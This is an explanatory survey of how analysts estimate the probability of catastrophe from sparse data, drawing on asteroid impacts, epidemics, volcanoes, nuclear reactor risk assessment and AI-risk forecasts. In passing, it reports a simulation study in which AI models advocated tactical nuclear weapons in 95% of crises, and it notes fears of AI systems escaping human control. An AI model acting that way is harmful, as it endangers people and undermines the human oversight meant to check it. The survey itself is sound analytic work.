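# Estimating the Probability of Catastrophe When Models Have Little Data Behind Them

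## What a catastrophe probability can rest on

A catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of a national or global disaster. Existential risks are the subset that would end humanity or permanently ruin its future. Governments, insurers and researchers estimate the chance of catastrophe from asteroid impacts, reactor accidents, pandemics, climate change and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI). For everyday dangers, they can count past cases, such as the number of house fires each year per thousand houses. When a catastrophe has never happened, they have no cases to count and must base the estimate on something else, perhaps smaller events of the same kind or a theory of how the catastrophe would happen, and sometimes little more than the judgement of people who have thought about it.

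In 2023, on Russ Roberts's podcast EconTalk, the economist Tyler Cowen challenged people who expect AI to destroy humanity to show their models. He said that there are many models of COVID and climate change that anyone can inspect and dislike, and "they're tested against data". For AI, he said, after some twenty years of serious discussion, "there isn't a single model done. Period. Flat out." The forum post *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk* reproduces the passage. The episode description, which Cowen (2023) reprinted in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, also includes the objection that people worried about AI would give up too much freedom to reduce a risk that is far from certain.

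Cowen was asking for both a written model and data to test it. A written model exposes its assumptions, so critics can point to the one that looks wrong, and data show whether the model predicts anything. People soon offered Cowen models of AI catastrophe that nobody had tested. These models lacked empirical grounding, which is the degree to which someone has checked a model's structure and inputs against observations of the thing it predicts. Grounding is also a problem for Cowen's good examples. Epidemiologists test their models on real epidemics and climate scientists test theirs on real climates, but neither group has data on the collapse of a civilisation. Two questions follow. Does having a model with data behind it make a catastrophe assessable, and is an estimate without one worthless?

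### Chance and ignorance

Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology illustrates the difficulty in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026) with a six-sided die. You have seen three faces, one with a star and two blank, and the other three are hidden.

When you roll a die, which face lands upwards is a matter of chance. Risk analysts call this kind of uncertainty aleatory, after the Latin word for dice. If you don't know whether there are stars on the hidden faces, your uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that it comes from lack of knowledge. You can remove it by turning the die over, but inspecting a fair die won't tell you how it will land. *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (Kutej and Rass, 2026), a review that drew on some 370 publications, makes the same distinction: more data can improve an estimate of the odds, but the variation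 itself remains.

The probability of rolling a star is 1/6 if the hidden faces are all blank and 4/6 if they all have stars. Lohn points out that 1/3 would be a reasonable answer, because a third of the faces you have seen have stars. Someone who instead gives each hidden face an even chance of a star will expect 1.5 more stars and answer 2.5/6, or about 42%. Both people have done the arithmetic correctly but disagree about faces that neither has seen. A listener who hears only "33%" or "42%" cannot tell that. The listener also cannot distinguish the first answer from that of someone who has inspected all six faces of another die and found exactly two stars.

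Probability theory uses the same mathematics for both kinds of uncertainty, and only its epistemic use is controversial, according to *Satellite conjunction analysis and the false confidence theorem* (2017), a paper on the risk of collisions in orbit. The distinction matters when you can choose between acting now and first finding out more. Without that choice, it may seem irrelevant if the die will roll just once, because you will see a star or you won't. *The use of multiple models within an organisation* (2020) makes this point about a single toss of a coin that may or may not be fair.

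For AI, most of the uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that it comes from a lack of knowledge. Lohn cites an analysis in which AI models advocated the use of tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. That frequency is valid for the simulations, but it can't be used to predict how a real crisis would develop or how far leaders would defer to a machine's advice. Part of the uncertainty comes from how developers build these systems. They run an optimisation process over vast amounts of data and then study the result, rather than assembling the system from components that a person designed and can interpret individually. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) gives this as a reason to expect the epistemic uncertainty to last as long as developers build AI this way.

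### Risk, uncertainty and outcomes nobody has listed

Economists usually trace a related distinction to Frank Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), which used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. People can measure it when they know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar cases. A champagne producer loses a nearly constant share of bottles to bursting, so it can treat the breakage as an ordinary cost and include it in the price. The owner of one building cannot predict whether it will burn, but an insurer of thousands of buildings can estimate roughly how many will.

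A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory has no such group to consult. Knight argued that the situation is too unusual for a table of similar decisions to be useful. The manufacturer will still form an estimate, and probably also a view of how reliable it is, and can write either as a fraction. Knight thought it "fatally misleading" to treat such a fraction as an objective probability.

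Knight considered the distinction between measurable risk and unmeasurable uncertainty one of degree, because nothing in experience is absolutely unique. For a person who faces one isolated case, Knight wrote, "there is no difference for conduct" between the two. Knight doubted that sensible people often regard a case as isolated, except when their whole fortune or their life depends on it. A global catastrophe is arguably such a case, because there would be no later rounds to average out the losses. On Knight's reasoning, people who must decide about one have to use a rough estimate much as they would use a measured risk.

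Knight's manufacturer at least knows what could happen: the extension pays or it does not. A regulator who worries that a new drug harms the liver knows what liver damage looks like and needs only its frequency. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, argue that advanced AI lacks even this, because nobody can list the harmful events to which the probabilities would attach. They take over a name for the condition, "radical uncertainty", from John Kay and Mervyn King. It hurts because the probabilities of a complete list of exclusive outcomes add up to one. If the list has gaps, nobody knows how much of that one to hold back for the missing entries. It is as if you did not know how many faces the die has. Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory, thought it "ridiculous" to apply that theory in such settings, as *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*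 (2026) notes. (The vocabulary is a nuisance here. Many decision theorists now call Knight's case "ambiguity" and keep "uncertainty" for the unlisted one.)

This argument is strong, but it does not apply to every estimate. The statement "Humans are extinct by 2100" has only two possible outcomes, true or false, but nobody can list every route to extinction. Adding up the probabilities of the routes people have imagined therefore leaves out the others. A single overall estimate avoids that omission, but it has no separate parts to check against data.

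### Three ways to justify a number

A forecaster who has estimated a probability still has to persuade people who doubt it. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say there are only three known ways to do this.

The first is induction from past frequencies, which is how insurers work. The second is deduction from a theory. Narayanan and Kapoor's example is Sherlock Holmes, who says before a stakeout that the chance of catching the suspect is exactly two-thirds. Holmes has worked out that the suspect is searching six busts of Napoleon for a jewel hidden in one of them. Because the rest of the suspect's behaviour is assumed to be predictable, Holmes can calculate the probability by counting busts. Real cases are rarely this simple, although asteroid impacts come close, because astronomers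 can combine a record of thousands of small impacts with physical calculation. The third is personal judgement. In Narayanan and Kapoor's view, a forecaster who relies on judgement still needs past cases or a theory, and the only difference is that the forecaster doesn't have to explain which of them the number came from.

This scheme is very nearly Knight's. He separated probabilities that one can calculate in advance, as with a perfect die, from those that need statistics, as with burning buildings, and put "estimates" in a third class. He also saw that one can grade an estimate without inspecting the reasoning behind it, by checking how the same person's other judgements have turned out. Forecasting tournaments now do this systematically. Narayanan and Kapoor accept such track records as support for geopolitical forecasts but deny that they carry over to forecasts of AI catastrophe.

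Induction requires a judgement about which past cases to count, even though it seems the most solid of the three. Suppose an insurer wants to estimate the chance that a young driver will have an accident this year. The insurer can use the accident rate of all drivers in the city, drivers of the same age, or drivers of the same age with the same type of car. The driver belongs to all of these groups, and their rates differ. A narrower group resembles the driver more closely but contains fewer accidents, so its rate is less stable. Statisticians call the chosen group a reference class, and they call the lack of a rule for picking the correct one the reference class problem.

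In car insurance, the choice of data might change the estimate by about 20%, Narayanan and Kapoor suggest, which an insurer can tolerate. The choice matters more when events are less ordinary. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, observed that a Greek exit from the euro would have been the first of its kind, but could be classed with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions. For human extinction through AI, people have tried comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Estimates based on these comparisons are unlikely to be within 20% of each other.

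### What a probability means when the event happens once

Some of the disagreement is about what a probability is. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*, Alan Hájek describes frequentists as identifying the probability of an attribute in a reference class with the proportion of the class that has it. A coin tossed only once then has a probability of heads of either 0 or 1, even if it is fair. To avoid this, some frequentists instead used the proportion that an endless series of tosses would approach. This gives a fair coin a probability of one half, but it still doesn't give an individual person a probability of dying. Richard von Mises, one of those frequentists, accepted this consequence and wrote that the phrase "probability of death" has "no meaning at all" when it refers to a single person, even if we know that person's health in detail.

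On this reading, a claim that AI has a 5% chance of causing human extinction this century is neither too high nor too low. There is only one such century and it belongs to no series, so the 5% is not a proportion of anything. But von Mises's view requires endless series, which do not exist, so, as Hájek points out, it gives no probability of death for a group of a million people either.

Bayesians treat a probability as a degree of belief, so it can apply to a single event as well as to a repeated one. Bruno de Finetti defined it through betting. If you would buy or sell, for 5 pence, a ticket that pays £1 if the event happens, your probability is 5%. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) describes how risk scientists instead compare the belief with something familiar. An assessor who says "one in six" is as confident that the event will happen as that a fair die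 will land on a given number. Either way, the probability describes the assessor's confidence given what they know, and it should change when new evidence arrives.

Degrees of belief still have to be consistent with one another. Suppose you price a £1 ticket on a catastrophe at 10 pence and a £1 ticket on its absence at 80 pence. Somebody can buy both from you for 90 pence and collect £1 whatever happens. Bayesians conclude that rational beliefs must obey the laws of probability, so that these two prices add up to £1. This requirement is weak, because someone who is 99% sure of doom and 1% sure of survival meets it, and so does someone with the figures reversed. It rules out contradictions among beliefs but doesn't test whether any of them fits the world. Many Bayesians therefore want something more, such as calibration, which is a match between stated probabilities and how often the events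 happen. An event that can happen only once has no frequency to match, so we can only check how the same person or method did on other events.

Bets on the end of the world raise a further problem, because the winner would have little use for the money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records that during the solar eclipse of August 1999, a man in Britain placed a bet that would have paid a million pounds if the world had ended. Philosophers avoid this problem by asking what price a person regards as fair for a bet, whether or not the person would ever place it.

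The Bayesian case for assigning probabilities to such events anyway rests on Frank Ramsey's remark that, in a sense, every decision is a bet. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion and would certainly prevent a disaster that would do $1 trillion in damage. If a government weighs costs by their probability, the safeguard is worth buying when the disaster has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. A government that declines is acting as if the chance were smaller, even if no official wrote down a figure. This is what people mean when they call one-off probabilities unavoidable. A choice can imply a probability, or at least a limit on one, without anybody having good grounds for it.

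Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no one has justified the probability estimates for AI catastrophe well enough for a government to restrict people's freedom based on them. Unlike frequentists, they accept in principle that unique events can have probabilities, so settling their objection requires examining the evidence behind each kind of estimate.

The discussion begins where data are least scarce, with records of smaller events that analysts can extrapolate to larger ones. It then covers engineers' risk models, whose estimates analysts can compare with later accidents. After those come safety arguments from physical theory, and the climate and epidemic simulations that Cowen held up as the standard. For AI, it covers forecasts and surveys, step-by-step models of a takeover, and models that start from capability tests and incident data. It ends with how to state ignorance openly and how to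 choose a policy while people still dispute the probability.

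## Extrapolating from records of smaller events

No recorded asteroid impact has killed a large part of humanity. But astronomers can estimate how often to expect one, because asteroids of all sizes follow the same physical laws and small ones hit the atmosphere several times a month.

### From small impacts to a global disaster

US satellites that detect nuclear tests also record the flash when an asteroid burns up. *Simulated LSST Observations of Real Metre-scale Imminent Impactors* (2026) counts 372 of these fireballs from 2015 to 2024, mostly from objects more than a metre across. Larger objects arrive less often. In *Decameter-sized Earth impactors*, Chow and Brown (2025) found 14 wider than about 7.5 metres in thirty years of satellite data. The largest, about 20 metres across, exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013 with the energy of 440,000 tons of TNT, and its blast wave injured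 about 1,600 people.

The largest asteroid that satellites have recorded entering the atmosphere was about 20 metres wide, and an asteroid one kilometre wide is about fifty times that width. If astronomers had only the satellite records of fireballs, they would have to extrapolate far beyond the data to estimate how often such large asteroids hit Earth. But they also have the craters on the Moon's dark plains, which preserve a record of some three billion years of impacts near Earth, and telescopes that find large asteroids still in orbit.

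For *NEOMOD 3*, Nesvorný, Vokrouhlický and colleagues (2024) started with more than 15,000 near-Earth asteroids that the Catalina Sky Survey's telescopes in Arizona detected between 2013 and 2022. To account for the many asteroids a survey misses, they simulated test asteroids on many different orbits and calculated what share the telescopes would have detected. If the survey would detect one in ten asteroids of some kind, each one it did detect counts as ten. They used infrared measurements to convert brightness into size, since a small pale asteroid can look as bright as a large dark one.

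This gave about 830 asteroids wider than a kilometre. Each has roughly two chances in a billion of hitting the Earth in a given year, so together they would produce about one impact every 600,000 years. The full calculation gives one every 640,000 years.

| Diameter above | Estimated number near Earth | Average time between impacts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 metres | 6.5 million | 40 years |
| 140 metres | 20,000 | 20,000 years |
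| 1 kilometre | 830 | 640,000 years |

The curve relating size to frequency, called the size-frequency curve, bends. The number of asteroids falls by a factor of about 220 between 10 metres and 100 metres, to 30,000, but by a factor of only 36 between 100 metres and a kilometre. Someone who knew only the first part of the curve and extended it in a straight line would expect about 140 kilometre-sized asteroids, a sixth of the actual estimate. Astronomers avoid this error because they have counted large asteroids too.

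The next step is to decide how large an impact would be a global disaster. Morrison, Chapman and Slovic (1993), in *The Impact Hazard*, defined one as an impact that kills more than a quarter of the world's population. Scaling up from the explosion that flattened a Siberian forest at Tunguska in 1908, they estimated that the blast from even a 100,000-megaton impact would devastate only about 0.1% of the Earth's surface, too little to kill that many people. A large enough impact could do so by throwing so much fine dust into the stratosphere that temperatures fall by several degrees for months and crops fail around the world. People would then starve, because few countries store a year's food.

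Morrison and colleagues put the threshold at 500,000 megatons, the energy of an impact by an asteroid about 1.5 kilometres wide. The size-frequency curve they used implies that impacts of at least that energy happen once every 500,000 years on average. The annual probability is therefore 1 in 500,000, or about 1 in 5,000 per century.

The frequency part of that number has held up well. In *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025) collected estimates, going back to 1941, of how often asteroids wider than 140 metres hit Earth. The estimates range widely, but one from 1958, about 1 in 22,000 a year, is close to recent ones, although astronomers have discovered thousands of asteroids since. Nugent and colleagues infer that the undiscovered asteroids probably move on the same kinds of orbit as the known ones. They make an exception for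 objects from outside the solar system, of which they knew only two.

The threshold is much less certain. Morrison and colleagues thought its energy could be ten times higher or lower. The National Academies' *Defending Planet Earth* (2010) gave a best estimate of an asteroid three kilometres wide, and Baum (2018), in *Uncertain human consequences*, argued that a sharp threshold may not exist at all. In the model of Nesvorný and colleagues, asteroids wider than five kilometres hit about once in 33 million years, so moving the threshold from one kilometre to five would cut the probability by a factor of about fifty. Researchers have checked their models of an impact's effects against volcanic eruptions and nuclear tests, but they have no large impact to check them against.

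The curve can be used to extrapolate the number of rocks, but the harm does not follow the same curve. Scaling up from Tunguska gives about 13 million deaths at the threshold energy, while the famine would kill more than a billion people. Small impacts do not darken the sky, so a worst-case estimate based on their casualties would be too low by a factor of about a hundred.

Even for asteroid impacts, the method's best case, two good sets of data differ by up to a factor of ten. At around ten metres, where satellite and telescope records overlap, Chow and Brown's fireball data imply an impact every two or three years, while several telescope-based estimates imply one every 20 to 40. Nesvorný and colleagues, using a slightly different size limit and an earlier fireball estimate, found a gap of about a factor of four, but *NEOMOD 2* (2023) gives that fireball estimate an uncertainty of only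 a factor of two. Small asteroids may be darker than the models assume, or the Earth's gravity may have torn larger bodies into fragments that are unusually likely to hit us. Chow and Brown looked for signs of such a break-up within the last 10,000 years or so and found none. The gap has little effect on the estimate for global disasters, which depends on much larger objects.

### A single asteroid

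A frequency applies to asteroids in general, but once astronomers have found a particular asteroid, they can calculate its orbit and estimate the chance that it will hit the Earth. The asteroid 2024 YR4, discovered in December 2024, is about 60 metres wide, large enough to destroy a city. NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) records how its estimated chance of hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032 changed in early 2025. The estimate rose from 2.3% to 3.1% on 18 February, the highest NASA had ever recorded for an object that large, and fell to 1.5% the next day. One more night of observations lowered it to 0.28%, and soon afterwards it was 0.004%.

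The European Space Agency's own estimate was 2.8% on 18 February, and ESA (2025) explained that the rise was to be expected. Suppose the observations leave 100 equally likely positions for the asteroid on the day, and the Earth occupies one of them, so the chance of impact is 1%. Better observations rule out 70 of the other positions, and the chance rises to 1 in 30. If the next observations rule out the Earth's position, the chance drops to zero. Most asteroids that will miss can go through the same rise before the drop.

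This uncertainty was almost entirely epistemic, because the asteroid was on a course that would either hit or miss and astronomers did not yet know which. After they ruled out an impact with Earth, a chance of about 4% remained that it would hit the Moon. The James Webb Space Telescope observed it again on 18 and 26 February 2026, and ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* (2026) reports that it will pass the Moon at more than 20,000 kilometres.

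The 3.1% estimate is supported by the orbital mechanics used to calculate it, which astronomers confirm each time they find an asteroid where they predicted it would be. The miss doesn't show that the estimate was right, since an asteroid with a 30% chance of impact would usually miss too.

### What a clean record shows

Often there is no curve to extend, and the only data are the years in which the catastrophe did not happen. If it has the same probability *p* every year and the years are independent, the chance of *n* years without it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is large, a long record without a catastrophe is very unlikely. Statisticians commonly reject any *p* that would have produced such a record less than 5% of the time.

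The largest *p* not ruled out satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05. The right side is almost exactly −3, and for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*. So *np* is about 3, and the upper bound on *p* is about 3/*n* per year.

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Over 80 years, that puts the upper bound on the annual probability at 3/80, or a little under 4%. The record is weak evidence for choosing among much lower probabilities. Eighty years without nuclear use would be almost certain if the annual probability were one in a million, and would still have a 92% chance if it were one in a thousand. The likelihood ratio in favour of the lower figure is only 1.08 to 1. Lowering the upper bound to one in a million would take three million years without nuclear use.

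The 4% figure is an upper bound, so the record doesn't suggest that the chance is near 4%. The bound also assumes that the probability stayed constant, which is hard to believe of a period that includes both the Cuban missile crisis and the end of the Cold War.

Humanity's survival gives a much longer record of natural dangers, and people have used it to argue that the risk from them must be small. Baum (2022), in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, finds flaws in that argument and thinks the risk could be significantly larger. Also, only survivors can examine such a record, a difficulty better discussed with the arguments from physical theory.

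### Fat tails

If you average the heights of a hundred adults, the next person you measure will hardly change the result, however tall they are. Heights roughly follow a bell curve, on which extreme values are so rare that they contribute almost nothing to the average. Death tolls from wars and epidemics instead have a fat tail, which means that extreme outcomes are much more likely than under a bell curve, and a single event can change the average substantially.

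The usual model of a fat tail is a power law, in which the chance that an event exceeds size *x* is proportional to 1/*x*^α. When α is 1, an event is a tenth as likely to exceed 10*x* as to exceed *x*, and a smaller α makes the tail fatter.

An invented type of disaster shows how an accurate record can underestimate the average death toll. Nine times in ten it kills one person, nine times in a hundred it kills ten, nine times in a thousand it kills a hundred, and so on up to a billion. Each of these ten sizes adds 0.9 deaths to the long-run average, which is therefore about 9 deaths per event. A record of 100 events would typically include about 90 that killed one person, 9 that killed ten and perhaps one that killed a hundred, for an average of 2.8. That is less than a third of the true average, even with a decent amount of data and no errors, because most of the expected deaths come from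 events too rare to appear in the record. A single event that killed a million people would raise the record's average to about 10,000.

If the sizes had no upper limit, the true average would be infinite whenever α was 1 or less. Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, concludes that in such cases people should not base decisions about risk on an average or on any single best estimate. Statisticians who need an estimate anyway can concentrate on the extremes. One standard method, which *Categorizing and Harmonizing Natural, Technological, and Socio-Economic Perils* describes, keeps only the events above a high threshold and fits a curve to those. That uses the most relevant data, at the cost of throwing most of the record away. (A tail can also become fat because the analyst has too few data to know its true shape. That argument comes from climate economics and belongs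 with the climate models.)

### Epidemics and eruptions

Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, applied methods of this kind to major epidemics of the past 2,500 years. They found an extremely fat tail, with an exponent well below 1, which would imply an infinite average death toll if deaths had no upper limit. The true average is finite because an epidemic cannot kill more than the world's population, but they still considered the risk of extreme epidemics large enough to call potentially existential. They argued that this risk should override conclusions that governments draw from ordinary epidemic simulations.

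*Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020) tested how much of this depends on the choice of curve. It fitted the same 72 epidemics with a power law and with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the death toll follows a bell curve. The two curves were very close over the range of the data but separate above it. Among epidemics that kill at least 33,000 people, where the fitted power law starts, about 1 in 50 would kill more than 3.3 billion under the power law, compared with about 1 in 700 under the log-normal. The 72 epidemics cannot show which curve is right, even though the two differ by a factor of about fourteen at the death tolls that matter for human survival.

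In *Intensity and Frequency of Extreme Novel Epidemics* (2021), Marani and colleagues divided the deaths from epidemics since 1600 by the world's population at the time and by each epidemic's length, so that epidemics from different centuries could be compared. They also found a slowly falling tail. The shape of the distribution stayed constant over the centuries, but the number of epidemics per year varied widely. They estimated a person's lifetime chance of experiencing a pandemic like COVID-19 at about 38%, and thought it could double in the coming decades as new diseases emerge from animals.

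Marani and colleagues' 38% is easier to trust than any figure for an epidemic that ends civilisation. The record contains pandemics as bad as COVID-19 and worse, so they had to estimate only how often such pandemics occur. Nothing in either data set is close to 3.3 billion deaths. Cirillo and Taleb have shown that the record gives no grounds for dismissing such an event, but this doesn't establish how probable it is.

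For volcanoes, the main weakness is that the record is incomplete. Geologists have missed many old eruptions because later ones bury the deposits and erosion removes them. *The global magnitude–frequency relationship for large explosive volcanic eruptions* (Rougier et al., 2018) allowed for this in re-estimating how often super-eruptions occur, meaning those that throw out at least a thousand billion tonnes of material. It put the interval between them at 17,000 years, with a 95% range from 5,200 to 48,000. An earlier estimate had put it between 45,000 and 714,000 years, so the new best estimate is less than half the shortest interval in the earlier range.

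The estimate also depends on the reference class. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal puts the chance of a caldera-forming eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years at about 1 in 14,000. If a super-eruption happens somewhere in the world every 17,000 years on average, the chance of one in the same period is about 1 in 340. Yellowstone gets most of the attention, but estimating the risk to the world's harvests requires the worldwide figure.

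### Whether AI incidents can support a curve

Extrapolation works for asteroids because one mechanism produces the whole range of sizes, the process has been fairly stable for a very long time, and astronomers have counted enough objects to see how their number changes with size. Human conflict meets the first two conditions less well, even when data are plentiful. Titotal extrapolated from records of terrorism, using a study of more than 13,000 attacks over fifty years. Deaths per attack closely followed a power law, which, when extended to the whole human population, gave a 3 in a billion chance that a terrorist attack would cause extinction in the next 50 years.

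Titotal advises against taking that number seriously. The trend held over three orders of magnitude, from attacks that killed a few people to attacks that killed thousands, and the extrapolation covers seven more. If the trend curved slightly downward, the estimate would be at least a thousand times smaller. The exponent also varied between 1.5 and 3 during the fifty years, a difference that changes the estimate by a factor of about 30 billion over seven orders of magnitude. And an attack that killed everyone would presumably involve something like an engineered disease, and a record of bombings and shootings contains almost no information about that.

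AI has far fewer recorded deaths than terrorism, and titotal judges that there are too few to establish a trend. AI incidents are also recorded less evenly than large fireballs, which satellites detect over most of the planet. Collections such as the AI Incident Database depend heavily on what journalists report. If the number of entries doubles, AI may have become more dangerous, more people may be using it, or journalists may have become more interested in it. There is also no unit like the megaton for comparing the sizes of incidents as different as a wrongful arrest after a faulty face match and a fatal driverless car crash.

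More data would fix some of this. The lack of a stable process is harder to fix, because developers replace their systems within months, and fewer and fewer people still use the systems involved in last year's incidents. People who fear an AI catastrophe are also mostly worried about a system that escapes human control or helps someone build a weapon. Today's fatal accidents mostly happen in other ways, so even a perfect count of them would leave out the routes these people fear, much as a count of blast deaths leaves out the famine after a large impact. Titotal expects that a curve through AI deaths, if someone could draw one, would give a very low probability of extinction but would describe only current technology. People who think the danger is small therefore cannot cite such a curve as evidence.

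Incident counts could still support narrower estimates. Losses from AI-assisted fraud, for example, involve many cases of broadly the same kind, so an insurer might reasonably use them to estimate the probability of a loss somewhat larger than any so far. That would require much less extrapolation than estimating the probability of human extinction from present accidents.

General-purpose chatbots have been in wide use for about four years without a global catastrophe, but this record is no more helpful. Four years is too short for 3/*n* to be a good approximation, and the exact formula gives an upper bound of 53% a year. Even this bound assumes that the annual chance stayed the same while the systems became far more capable.

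## Engineering risk models compared with actual accidents

A newly designed reactor or spacecraft has no accident record, but it is built from pumps, valves, switches and engines, and engineers know from tests and older machines how often many of these parts fail. In probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), analysts list the combinations of failures that would cause an accident, give each failure a probability, and combine these to estimate the chance of an accident. NASA (2016) says they are trying to determine what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Engineers have applied PRA to machines that later had accidents, so it is one of the few ways of estimating the probability of rare disasters that anyone can check against events.

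### Fault trees and event trees

Suppose a reactor loses grid power once every ten years. It then depends on two diesel generators to run the pumps that cool its core. If neither generator starts, the operators have a few hours to restore power before the core melts, and they fail one time in ten.

An event tree follows the accident forwards in time. It begins with the loss of grid power and splits at each safeguard, with one branch for success and one for failure. The yearly probability of the branch that ends in a melted core is 1/10 (the grid fails) × the chance that neither generator starts × 1/10 (the operators fail).

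The analyst finds the missing number with a fault tree, which traces a failure back to its causes. Suppose a generator fails to start if its fuel pump fails, which happens 6 times in 1,000, or if its starter motor fails, which happens 4 times in 1,000. Either fault is enough, so the analyst adds the probabilities, which is accurate enough when they are small, and gets 1 in 100. The reactor loses backup power only if both generators fail, so the analyst multiplies 1/100 by 1/100 and gets 1 in 10,000. The whole branch then has a probability of 1 in a million per year.

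Multiplying the failure probabilities is correct only if the generators fail independently. Suppose both are in the same basement, and one grid failure in a hundred comes from a flood that also swamps the basement. The chance of losing both generators when the grid fails is then slightly more than 1 in 100, and the chance of a melted core rises from 1 in a million per year to about 1 in 10,000. A third generator in the same basement would cut the risk by only about 1%, but an analyst who left out floods would calculate that it cuts the risk a hundredfold.

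Much the same thing happened at Fukushima in Japan in 2011. The plant had 13 backup diesel generators (Raju, 2014, *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*), and a tsunami disabled 12 of them at once. If each had a 1 in 10 chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of 12 failing in the same year would be about 1 in 100 billion.

Engineers already knew about shared causes in the late 1960s, when US regulators worried that a reactor might fail to shut down when needed. The manufacturer General Electric put the odds at less than 1 in 400 trillion, while the regulators' staff thought a shutdown system might fail once in 1,000 attempts. Part of the disagreement was over shared causes such as an electrical fire or a manufacturing defect, according to *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021). Such a defect had already disabled the shutdown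 relays of a reactor in West Germany.

Modern analysts try to include shared causes of failure in their models. *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) reports that the probabilistic risk assessment for the Leibstadt plant in Switzerland has 4,260 fault trees and 350 groups of components that a common cause could disable. But analysts still have to think of each cause and estimate how often it occurs, and nobody can prove that their list is complete. In 30% of the notable near misses at US reactors between 2000 and 2010, events followed a course that was missing from the regulator's models.

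### The 1975 estimate for reactors

Early estimates of the chance of a major reactor accident varied widely. In the 1960s the US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, obtained two. Contractors who used the limited operating data could conclude only that such accidents happened no more than once in 500 years of operation. A second estimate, which combined judgement with failure data, put the chance between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million billion per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). Wellock writes that the regulatory staff considered both estimates useless.

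In 1972 the Commission turned to Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. His team of about 60 people spent three years and about $4 million building fault trees and event trees for American reactors. Their report, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), was the first full PRA of a nuclear plant. The team estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years.

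The team also called it significant that such reactors had run for some 200 reactor-years without melting any fuel. By the 3/*n* rule, that record rules out only rates above about 1 in 67 per reactor-year, so almost all the support for 1 in 20,000 came from the model. This weakness was obscured in the executive summary. In a later history, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission admitted that the team had presented its low probabilities with more confidence than the limited data justified.

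Fierce criticism of the calculations led the regulator to set up an outside review in 1977 and partly reject the study in 1979. The reviewers still concluded that fault and event trees, with adequate data, were the best tool available for the purpose, according to the *TMI-2 Reports Summary*. In *Expert Opinion and Statistical Evidence*, Apostolakis and Mosleh (1979) estimated the melt rate from operating experience and near misses, then used Bayes' theorem to adjust it for Rasmussen's figure, which they treated as the opinion of one expert whose credibility was open to dispute.

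A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted in March 1979, and accidents followed at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) compares these three accidents with about 15,000 reactor-years of commercial operation worldwide. That is one accident per 5,000 reactor-years, four times the predicted rate of one per 20,000. The first two accidents happened within the first 4,000 reactor-years, a rate of one per 2,000, or ten times the prediction.

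Neither multiple is precise. With only three events, the usual 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 1 in 24,000 to 1 in 1,700. Rasmussen's figure is just inside it, but if that figure were right, the chance of three or more accidents would have been only about 4%. The tenfold figure comes from a period that ends soon after an accident, and choosing such a period makes any rate look high. Rasmussen's team also gave their accident probabilities a margin of error of a factor of five either way. If the same margin applies to core melts, the overall record falls inside it.

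Benjamin and colleagues argue that only the Fukushima accident came from a kind of risk that Rasmussen's team had assessed. At Three Mile Island, the control room instruments did not show the operators what was happening, a problem the team had left out when estimating how often emergency cooling would fail. At Chernobyl, the operators took dangerous actions of a kind that no risk analysis then covered. Counting only Fukushima gives a rate of 1 in 15,000, close to the prediction, so on this view the error came from what the team omitted. Wellock is more generous and credits the study with identifying key weaknesses that led to Three Mile Island. Both can be true, since analysts may see a weakness and still underestimate how often it will contribute to an accident.

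### Raju's test and the argument over counting

Estimates for newer reactors are much lower than Rasmussen's. The French company Areva estimated about 7 core-damage accidents in 10 million reactor-years for its EPR design. Westinghouse gave 5 in 10 million for its AP1000, and Indian officials gave 1 in 10 million for the Russian-designed reactors at Kudankulam. Raju asked how likely such rates are, given past accidents.

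Raju began by treating all accident rates as equally likely and then applied Bayes' theorem, which gives more weight to the rates that fit the record better. If there have been *n* accidents in *T* reactor-years, the probability that the true rate is no higher than some very small λ is about (λ*T*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*n* + 1)!. Raju counted eight accidents in 15,247 reactor-years. At Areva's rate, the expected number of accidents in that time, λ*T*, is only 0.011. The formula then gives a probability of about 5 in a trillion trillion that the true rate is that low.

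Raju did not want anyone to take that number literally, and recalculated it under assumptions more favorable to the industry. Counting Fukushima's three reactors as one accident raises the probability to 3 in a billion billion. Also assuming that safety improves exponentially with experience raises it to about 1 in 100 billion. Raju concluded that the method is "seriously flawed".

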